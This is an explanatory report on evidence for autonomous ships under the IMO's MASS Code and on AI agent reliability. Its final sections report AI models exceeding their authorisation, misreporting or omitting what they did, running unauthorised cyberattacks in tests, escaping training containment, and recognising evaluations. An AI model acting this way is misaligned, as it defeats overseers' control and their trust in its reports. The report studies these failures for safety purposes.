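Some of the evidence for a system still applies when it is used on another ship or route. ClassNK's qualification of ARS was intended to support its use on both a container ship and the island ferry, and the 84 basic encounters are not specific to one place. But a new route needs its own scenarios, based on local traffic, and judges who know the waters. The standards also require a new risk assessment whenever the operating conditions change. A different hull may also turn and stop differently. Genbu and Mikage both sail between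 Kobe and Nagoya, so they share some local hazards, but Genbu is 38 metres longer and had to pass its own assessment.

The hardest extension is from a crewed ship to an uncrewed one. A driverless taxi can often park in unsuitable weather, and its operator can suspend the service. A ship that meets fog halfway from Kushiro to Hitachi may be hours from port, and stopping among fishing boats may not be safe. If a crew is aboard to take over, the system's approved conditions can exclude fog, but the owner of an uncrewed ship has to show either that the system can handle fog or that the ship can wait safely until it clears.

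## The IMO's code for autonomous ships: voluntary rules first

Norway and Japan approved their ships under national procedures, which other countries do not have to recognise. Ships that trade between countries need rules that many governments accept. IMO adopted a first set of such rules, the MASS Code, in May 2026 after nearly a decade of negotiation, and it took effect on 1 July. The Code is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments can test it while IMO prepares a binding version.

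The adopted text is annex 16 of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, which broadly means those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Almost nobody has experience with autonomous ships of this kind, and hardly any of the vessels that have provided evidence so far qualify. Yara Birkeland and Japan's four ships sail domestic routes, Reach Remote 1 is too small, and Defiant is a naval vessel. Governments can still apply the code to ships outside this group, and IMO invites them to do so, as far as practicable, for cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage.

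### Goals instead of specifications

A prescriptive rule tells the owner what to install. It might, for instance, require a camera that can detect another ship's lights at six miles. An owner who fits that camera has complied, and the people who wrote the rule are responsible for judging that six miles is enough. A goal-based rule states what the ship must achieve and lets the designer choose the means. The code's rule on collision avoidance has three levels:

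- **Goal:** the ship navigates safely.
- **Functional requirement:** the navigation system has a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings.
- **Expected performance:** decisions to change course or speed are timely and based on an assessment of the risk, and they do not create another situation with an intolerable risk.

According to the IMO's account of the May session, only the third part of the code, which covers functions such as navigation, fire safety and machinery, is goal-based. The first two parts, which include the approval process, are prescriptive. Morgan (2026) defends the goal-based approach in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, an article for the trade news site gCaptain, arguing that the technology changes so fast that a prescriptive code written now could be obsolete before it became mandatory.

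Goal-based rules move much of the burden of proof to the applicant, whom the code calls the submitter. If the evidence is inconclusive, the ship does not get its certificate. The submitter has to show that the ship's cameras, software and people can together avoid a collision in time, rather than just that a camera matches the specification. The submitter must also list every departure from existing rules, justify each alternative as equivalent and state that the ship has met the agreed criteria.

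Putting this burden on the developer is reasonable, since the developer knows the system best and profits from it. But it doesn't help Norwegian developers, who complain that they cannot tell beforehand what the authority will finally require. The code gives no figure for "timely" and defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the submitter and the authority have to work out what these words mean for each ship.

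### As safe as a conventional ship

The overall standard in the IMO's code is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". The submitter and the flag state's authority agree on how to judge whether a ship meets it. The code sets no numerical reliability target, such as a maximum rate of accidents or failures, and no minimum number of test hours or simulated encounters. Its footnotes refer to IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by their tolerated failure rate, but the code doesn't assign any of those grades to a ship's functions.

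One problem with this standard is that some conventional ships are safer than others. If well-run ships had one serious accident per 2,000 ship-years and badly run ones had one per 500, an operator would need about 6,000 accident-free ship-years to show that its autonomous ships were as safe as the well-run ones, but only about 1,500 to show that they were as safe as the badly run ones.

The code also does not specify which risks an applicant may trade off against each other, including whether a lower risk to people aboard can offset a higher risk to others. An uncrewed ship has no crew to injure, so it could harm fewer people overall even if it collided with other vessels more often, but the fishermen in those vessels might not consider it as safe as a conventional ship.

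There is still a good argument for leaving out a target accident rate. No one could prove that the first autonomous ship of any design met one, so authorities would probably have had to accept other evidence instead, as they did with aircraft software.

The disadvantage is that governments may reach different decisions, which becomes a problem if a ship changes its flag. Its certificate then lapses, and the new flag state must check for itself that the ship complies. The IMO could have reduced this problem by setting figures for properties that a developer can measure in a few months, such as how often an emergency procedure works when someone triggers it.

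### From concept to certificate

The approval process has five steps, some of which can overlap:

1. The submitter describes the intended operation and identifies the main risks.
2. The submitter completes a full risk assessment, divides the tasks between people and machines, and writes a test plan. The authority can then approve the preliminary design.
3. The submitter tests the systems and the ship.
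4. The authority checks the results and decides whether to give final approval.
5. The ship operates under any conditions that the authority has attached.

The main document is the **concept of operations**. It states which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, who supervises them and from where, and the route, weather and traffic limits within which the ship may operate. The code's model document suggests, for example, a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its own limits.

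The owner has to review this document after any change to hardware, software or management. If the concept changes (the code's example is a remote operations centre that takes on a second ship), the submitter repeats the affected part of the risk assessment. The authority may decide how much work that involves, so different governments may treat the same software update differently.

The **risk assessment** covers single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as contaminated fuel. Protection should come mainly from independent layers, and their number should be in proportion to the risk. The submitter then has to check that these layers work.

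**Testing** includes feeding the systems incorrect and unexpected data. This might have exposed the fault on the Royal Majesty, whose autopilot accepted positions the GPS receiver had marked as invalid. The IMO recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test of the ship, but simulation cannot replace full-scale testing. The code gives no guidance on how far an authority may rely on simulated results for encounters too rare to stage at sea.

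A ship needs a certificate to operate, but may have to operate before anyone can gather the evidence for one. An authority can therefore issue a **provisional certificate** before the full-scale test, once the individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results. The certificate is valid only for a stated area and period, and the ship needs extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. Having a crew on board would presumably count as a safeguard. Japan's "initial MASS" stage has the same purpose. A provisional certificate allows a ship to build up a record, but the code sets no minimum length for the test period, so the record may be too short to mean much.

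### Fallback states

A ship that cannot stay within its operating limits has to enter a **fallback state** that its designers chose in advance, such as anchoring or holding its position. If only one system has a fault, the ship can continue in a "degraded state" as long as it remains within its overall limits. If the risk assessment shows a need, the ship must have more than one independent fallback available at any time.

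How much a second fallback helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If a ship leaves its limits ten times a year and its only fallback fails once in 100 attempts, it will be left without a working fallback about once in ten years. With a second fallback that is just as reliable and fully independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 years. If 10% of the failures had causes that disabled both fallbacks, it would happen about once in 90 years.

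Fallback states are also easier to test than collision avoidance, because engineers can trigger them deliberately. About 300 successful activations in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that a fallback fails less than once in 100 attempts. A developer could complete these in a few months, although tests in a calm fjord would show little about how the fallback performs in storms. Some fallbacks work only in certain places. A ship can anchor near the coast, but in mid-ocean it needs another way to wait safely.

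### The master and the people ashore

Under the IMO's code, every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and can intervene when necessary. The master can work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. An owner who wants to leave one technician aboard to look after the engines would therefore have to keep a master aboard too. Kongsberg's plan to move the chief engineer ashore first and the captain last fits this rule.

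A ship can have several masters in turn on one voyage, but only one at a time. The code does not specify whether one master can be responsible for several ships at once. The answer will affect how much owners can save on wages.

The code treats a centre almost as part of the ship:

- The centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, with a record of its restrictions and the quality of its connection.
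- Its operators must be at least as well qualified as the international rules for seafarers require.
- A failure at the centre must not leave the ship in an unsafe state.
- Two places must not be able to control the ship at the same time.
- A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing document for each, and the flag states concerned must approve its overall plan for keeping watch.

A government may also treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the rules on keeping watch can cover people ashore. This could help where, as in Norway, the rules require the navigational watch to be kept on the bridge. According to IMO, one delegation objected that there was not yet enough experience with such centres to decide this, and wanted to wait for evidence from ships in operation. The working group kept the provision, so IMO has allowed governments to relax this rule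 before that evidence is available.

The code is stricter about removing human supervision altogether. It states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and that the responsible people must always be ready to take over. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction and asks whether any function can be completely autonomous if people must oversee every function. She adds that the code requires a minimum number of people on board.

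Friedman was working from a late draft. The adopted text lets remote operators fill posts in the minimum crew, so the second point does not apply to it. The contradiction is also milder than she suggests, because software can make its own decisions within stated conditions while a person can still override it. But she is right that the code leaves little room for a fully autonomous ship, since even a ship with nobody aboard depends on people ashore.

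The code therefore also depends on how well people take over from the autonomous system. It requires that they have "ample time" and enough information to do so, and that they can take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No supervisor can guarantee a takeover without risk, and the code does not specify how often takeovers must succeed.

Friedman also raises a legal problem that a good safety record would not solve. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, but passage may not count as innocent if a ship gathers information that threatens the country's security. An autonomous ship's cameras and other sensors might collect such information incidentally, and the coastal state could then object to the ship's passage.

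### The experience-building phase

IMO plans to use the voluntary code to gather evidence for the mandatory one, during what it calls the experience-building phase. Delegations at the May session wanted this phase to make the code more reasonable, effective and practicable. IMO summarises several proposals for organising it:

- **Norway** and its co-sponsors drew on experience with other IMO rules.
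- **The Republic of Korea** proposed three stages, similar to the phase that followed IMO's convention on ballast water.
- **Japan** wanted IMO to define the purpose of the phase and to collect three categories of feedback on a standard form.
- **One Sea**, an association of companies that work on autonomous shipping, asked for standardised data, a record of what is holding the technology back, and strict deadlines.

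One Sea's members would benefit from early binding rules, which may explain the interest in deadlines. Other delegations warned against making reporting too burdensome and said that developing countries have limited capacity to take part. One view was that the quality of the rules should come before meeting the 2030 target.

The committee agreed to hold the phase, but its working group ran out of time before it could discuss a framework. The committee left the framework until its December 2026 session, along with the reporting form, the database specifications and the detailed requests to IMO's specialist sub-committees. IMO has not yet published a framework, so the code came into effect without an agreed way to report experience with it.

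The IMO intends to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. If the reporting form is ready by the start of 2027, the drafters will have one to two years of comparable reports while they do most of the drafting.

Several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but decided to keep working towards adoption in 2030, and accepted that it might have to revisit the date. IMO's road map also includes an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough, after which IMO could postpone its entry into force.

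### Whether the early fleet can supply the evidence

IMO doesn't say how many ships are crewless or remotely operated. The table is based on two assumptions: 20 ships are under the code at the start of 2027, and there are no serious accidents. It compares a fleet that stays the same size with one that doubles every year. If IMO kept the same interval between adoption and entry into force, a code entering into force in 2036 would be adopted in about mid-2034.

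| Fleet | Ship-years by mid-2030 | Accident rate ruled out | Ship-years by mid-2034 | Accident rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ships throughout | 70 | Above 1 in 23 | 150 | Above 1 in 50 |
| 20 ships, doubling every year | 220 | Above 1 in 73 | 3,820 | Above 1 in 1,270 |

(The rates are serious accidents per ship-year, with 95% confidence.)

By 2030, neither fleet comes close to the 3,000 ship-years needed to demonstrate the illustrative target of one serious accident per 1,000 ship-years. Four more years would add much more evidence if the fleet kept doubling, but that would require more than 2,500 ships in 2034. If the fleet stayed small, the delay would add little evidence. Waiting until 2036 is therefore easier to justify as a way to allow more time to write and test the rules than as a way to prove that the ships are safe.

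Even these figures are optimistic, because they combine different kinds of ship. One ship under the code may have only its engines monitored from shore, while another navigates itself. If the 70 ship-years came equally from seven kinds of ship, each kind would have ten, which would rule out only accident rates above about one in three a year.

The owners who volunteer may not be typical either. The first to apply the code will probably be careful and work under governments with experienced inspectors, while a mandatory code will also cover less careful owners. Companies still seeking approval also have a reason not to report near misses.

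Smaller events can provide better evidence. If the constant fleet entered a fallback state five times per ship each year, it would have 350 such events by mid-2030. If every fallback worked, the IMO could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.9%. For this, it would need to know how many fallbacks worked and how many failed, so the reporting form should include both. The form should also include the hours spent in each mode of operation and the number of times people took over.

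Ships under the code already have to record enough data to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions. But they have to keep the data for only 30 days and provide it only when authorities or accident investigators ask. Unless the framework requires regular reports, much of the most useful evidence could be lost within weeks.

The code's certificates could make it easier to combine reports from different ships. Each comes with a standard record of the ship's functions, who or what performs each one, and where the supervisors are. Analysts could use these records to group similar functions. Results for remote engine monitoring on ten ships might then be comparable even if the ships navigated differently.

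IMO could also consider data from ships that do not formally use its code. Ships with HiNAS Control may soon produce far more operating experience than any uncrewed fleet, but many of them may stay outside the code. Under the code, more automation alone does not make a ship autonomous, and the code applies only where a government finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO has already decided to consider papers from Japan on the MEGURI2040 ships and from Russia on Russian-flagged ships, so it could accept data on supervised navigation too.

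### The case for starting anyway

Before it adopts a mandatory code, the IMO needs to know whether the rules lead authorities to approve safe ships and reject unsafe ones. It does not need to prove first that autonomous ships are safe, because a code that puts the burden of proof on applicants can be useful even if most of them fail to meet it.

Even with a small fleet, IMO could test whether the code's criteria are clear by giving the same application to five flag states and comparing their decisions. If two approved the ship, two refused and one asked for another year of trials, IMO would learn that the criteria were too vague, without waiting for an accident. A few applications would also show which documents inspectors use and which requirements developers cannot meet. It is much harder to establish whether the approved ships are as safe as conventional ones, and the early fleet cannot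 provide enough evidence to do so by 2030.

Delaying all rules until that evidence exists would not stop autonomous ships from sailing. Norway and Japan approved theirs before the code existed, and other governments could keep doing so, with different records and standards. The voluntary code at least provides a common format for evidence, and provisional certificates can limit the harm while operators collect it. A voluntary code is also easier to correct than a treaty, since governments can stop applying a provision that does not work.

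IMO risks treating the voluntary text as settled. It designed the code so that it could later become mandatory, and the timetable leaves little time to revise the text in light of experience. Vague criteria could then become binding because governments had grown used to them. The best protection would be to decide in advance which results from the experience-building phase would delay or change the mandatory code. For example, IMO could postpone adoption if flag states reached different decisions on the same application, or if reports came from too few ships to show how often takeovers and fallbacks fail.

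## AI software agents: long tasks, uneven reliability

An AI software agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task in many steps. Tests of ships at sea are slow and expensive, but a developer can test hundreds of copies of an agent at once. There is therefore far more evidence about agents than about ships, but much of it is not evidence of reliability, because it shows that an agent can sometimes complete a long task and still fail too often on much shorter ones.

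### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

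METR estimates the horizon in three steps:

1. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.
2. It runs the agent on each task several times, usually six to eight, and marks each run as a pass or a fail.
3. It fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the human time t:

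P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. To judge whether that is a large drop, we need something to compare it with. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt, so the agent might have a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time. Its success rate would then halve with every additional h minutes, like a radioactive sample:

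P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

For Opus 4.5, this model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the actual estimate.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant chance of failure | Longest task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The values in the last two rows are extrapolated from the two curves, and nobody has measured them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An owner who wants to run an agent unsupervised needs to know how it performs at these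 high success rates.

### What the low 80% horizon may mean

Part of the difference comes from the measurement. METR (2026) reported in March that a mistake in its fitting method had made every curve too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. The fitted curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better.

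The human times are uncertain too. METR found that a researcher's estimate is within a factor of four of the true time in only 80% of cases. These errors cause some short tasks to be recorded as long and vice versa, which flattens the curve.

These problems explain only part of the difference. After correcting the fitting mistake, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is still about ten times its 80% horizon. A rough correction for errors in the human times reduces the ratio to about six, but a constant chance of failure would give about three.

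One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. According to Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton fitted curves that allow the chance of failure to change during a task and found that it seemed to decline, and Ord then abandoned his constant failure rate. Zhao objects that the curves cannot show a decline within a task, because they compare different tasks rather than following an agent through one.

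Suppose an agent's chance of failure per minute is constant within each task, but half the tasks of any length are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The average success rate would be 67% on 30-minute tasks, 55% on one-hour tasks and 47% on two-hour tasks. If every task had the same failure rate, success would fall from 67% at 30 minutes to about 20% at two hours. The decline slows in the mixed case because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though its chance of failure per minute within each task stays the same.

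Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, its runs will agree far more often than if each result were a coin toss. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found some evidence against a declining chance of failure for five leading models. But the result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data and, for METR's newer set of tasks, on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao thinks settling the question will take experiments that vary the length of the same task.

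METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which tasks fell into each group could safely delegate a good deal of work to the agent despite its mediocre average. If failures instead occurred at random throughout long tasks, dividing the work into short stages and checking each one would help more.

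### Horizons longer than the tests

Time horizons have grown quickly. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The warning is needed because the set has only about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR is also most likely to have overestimated the times for the longest tasks. If an agent completes most of these, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so a handful of tasks can change the result a great deal. Without the tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it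 had not trained the model on those problems.

Running an agent on a 40-hour task may be cheap, but gathering evidence of its reliability is still expensive, because someone has to design the task and pay several experts to spend a week on it. By the zero-failure bound, even a perfect score on 230 tasks would rule out only failure rates above about 1.3%, and only for tasks like those in the set.

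### More accurate, but not much more consistent

Time horizons concern only whether an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four other properties from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** the agent gets similar results, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
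- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** it seldom breaks the rules it was given, and does little harm when it does.

They divided these into twelve measurements and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which involve issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

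Accuracy rose much faster than the combined score for the first three properties, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on other attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled a broken tool well, but many were sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

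The predictability results matter most for anyone who wants to use a person as a fallback. Recent models' confidence matches their overall success rate more closely than older models' did. On GAIA, however, their confidence has not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models it is worse. An agent that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a supervisor decide which answers to check.

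These scores do not measure reliability as the probability of working without failure, since an agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent. The combined score may rise slowly partly because most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measurements. Each test used only one agent design, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the inconsistency between runs is direct evidence that one success is a poor predictor of the next attempt.

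Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 0.99 both for an agent that seriously breaks a rule in 1% of tasks and for one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were not severe. But even if an agent broke no rules in the 26 tasks, its violation rate on new tasks of the same kind could still be as high as about 11%.

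They argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer can review the output before using it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model had become better at finishing difficult work, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests it tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that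 it used external tools when this was unsafe.

The improvement and the problem may be related. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less inclined to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within the permitted scope. An agent that always works around obstacles will finish more tasks than one that stops at each of them, but it will sometimes bypass a restriction that its user wanted in place.

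False reports also weaken supervision, because a user who relies on the agent's summary may never learn that something went wrong. The Royal Majesty's officers had the same difficulty, because the same fault caused errors in both the autopilot and their display.

The press reports do not give failure rates or a pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how far the model fell short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published figures for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised cyberattack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after the testers had told it anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off, so the 29.2% figure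 applies to the model alone, not the product customers use.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. One of the old problems seems to remain in some form. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's safety document records that the new model more often leaves obstacles it met out of its reports on its work. OpenAI says it is investigating the cause. Without comparable figures for the two versions, it is unclear whether the problem had become smaller or OpenAI was relying more on other safeguards.

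Newer models do not always get worse in this respect. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do.

### Safety cases for training

An agent can do damage before its release, because developers train it by letting it attempt tasks with real tools. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model found a gap in the network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

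On 29 September, OpenAI proposed practices for training models by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, including the use of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use these to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines did not cover the use of finished models.

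In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release. It did not promise to have outsiders approve each case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given system and context, but a model keeps changing during training, so evidence about its behavior may be out of date within days.

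A safety case for training must therefore depend largely on containment, which changes less than the model does. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it cannot yet fully trust the model's behaviour. It trains its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment.

It has also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, according to IT之家. Engineers can test this as often as they like, just as they can test a ship's fallback state. But the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, which could account for much of the delay in September.

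### Cheap tests that an agent may recognise

In principle, METR could complete the roughly 1,000 runs it needs to evaluate one model in about a day, although breakdowns and checks usually stretch this to a week or two. By comparison, Yara Birkeland took two years to make 175 voyages. A developer can also repeat all the runs after an update, so outdated evidence is less of a problem for agents than for ships.

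But a ship's developer can specify its route and weather limits, while users may ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything. Nobody knows which tasks it will be given or how often, so its failure rate on chosen tasks does not tell us its failure rate in service. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones. A company can gain some of the ship developer's advantage by giving an agent one narrow job, such as entering invoices, and testing it on last year's invoices.

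Unlike a diesel engine, an AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 1% of real tasks. It has a 5% chance of completing 300 realistic tests without doing so. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to 55%. If it recognises all of them, it will pass every test, however many are run. The 80% is illustrative, but Infobae reports that OpenAI's own tests found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised evaluations.

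Recognising a simulation could also make an agent look worse than it is, because it may attack more freely if it believes its targets are not real. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation might have influenced GPT-6 Astra's behaviour.

OpenAI has proposed tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. It can also make tests more like ordinary work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment with traffic from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. Such tests should be harder to recognise, and they reflect how common each kind of task is, but they cover only what employees have asked for so far, with the access they had at the time.
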